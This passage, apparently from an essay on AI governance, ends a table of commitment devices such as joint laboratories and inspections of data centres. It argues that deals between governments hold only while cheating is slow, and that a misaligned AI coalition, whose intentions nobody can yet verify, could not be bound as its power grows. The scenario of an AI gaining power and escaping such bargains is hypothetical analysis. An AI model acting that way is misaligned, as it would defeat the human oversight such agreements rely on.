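| Joint laboratory | Existing laboratories and data centres | Political agreement, and a check on secret laboratories |

The devices that two governments could start using now would preserve a deal only while cheating was slow or had a limited payoff. An aligned and a misaligned coalition would have more trouble using them, because a misaligned AI system may have no declared data centres to inspect and no institutions to merge. People could bind such a system to its share as its power grew only if they could verify what it will do, which they can't yet do even for models they train themselves.
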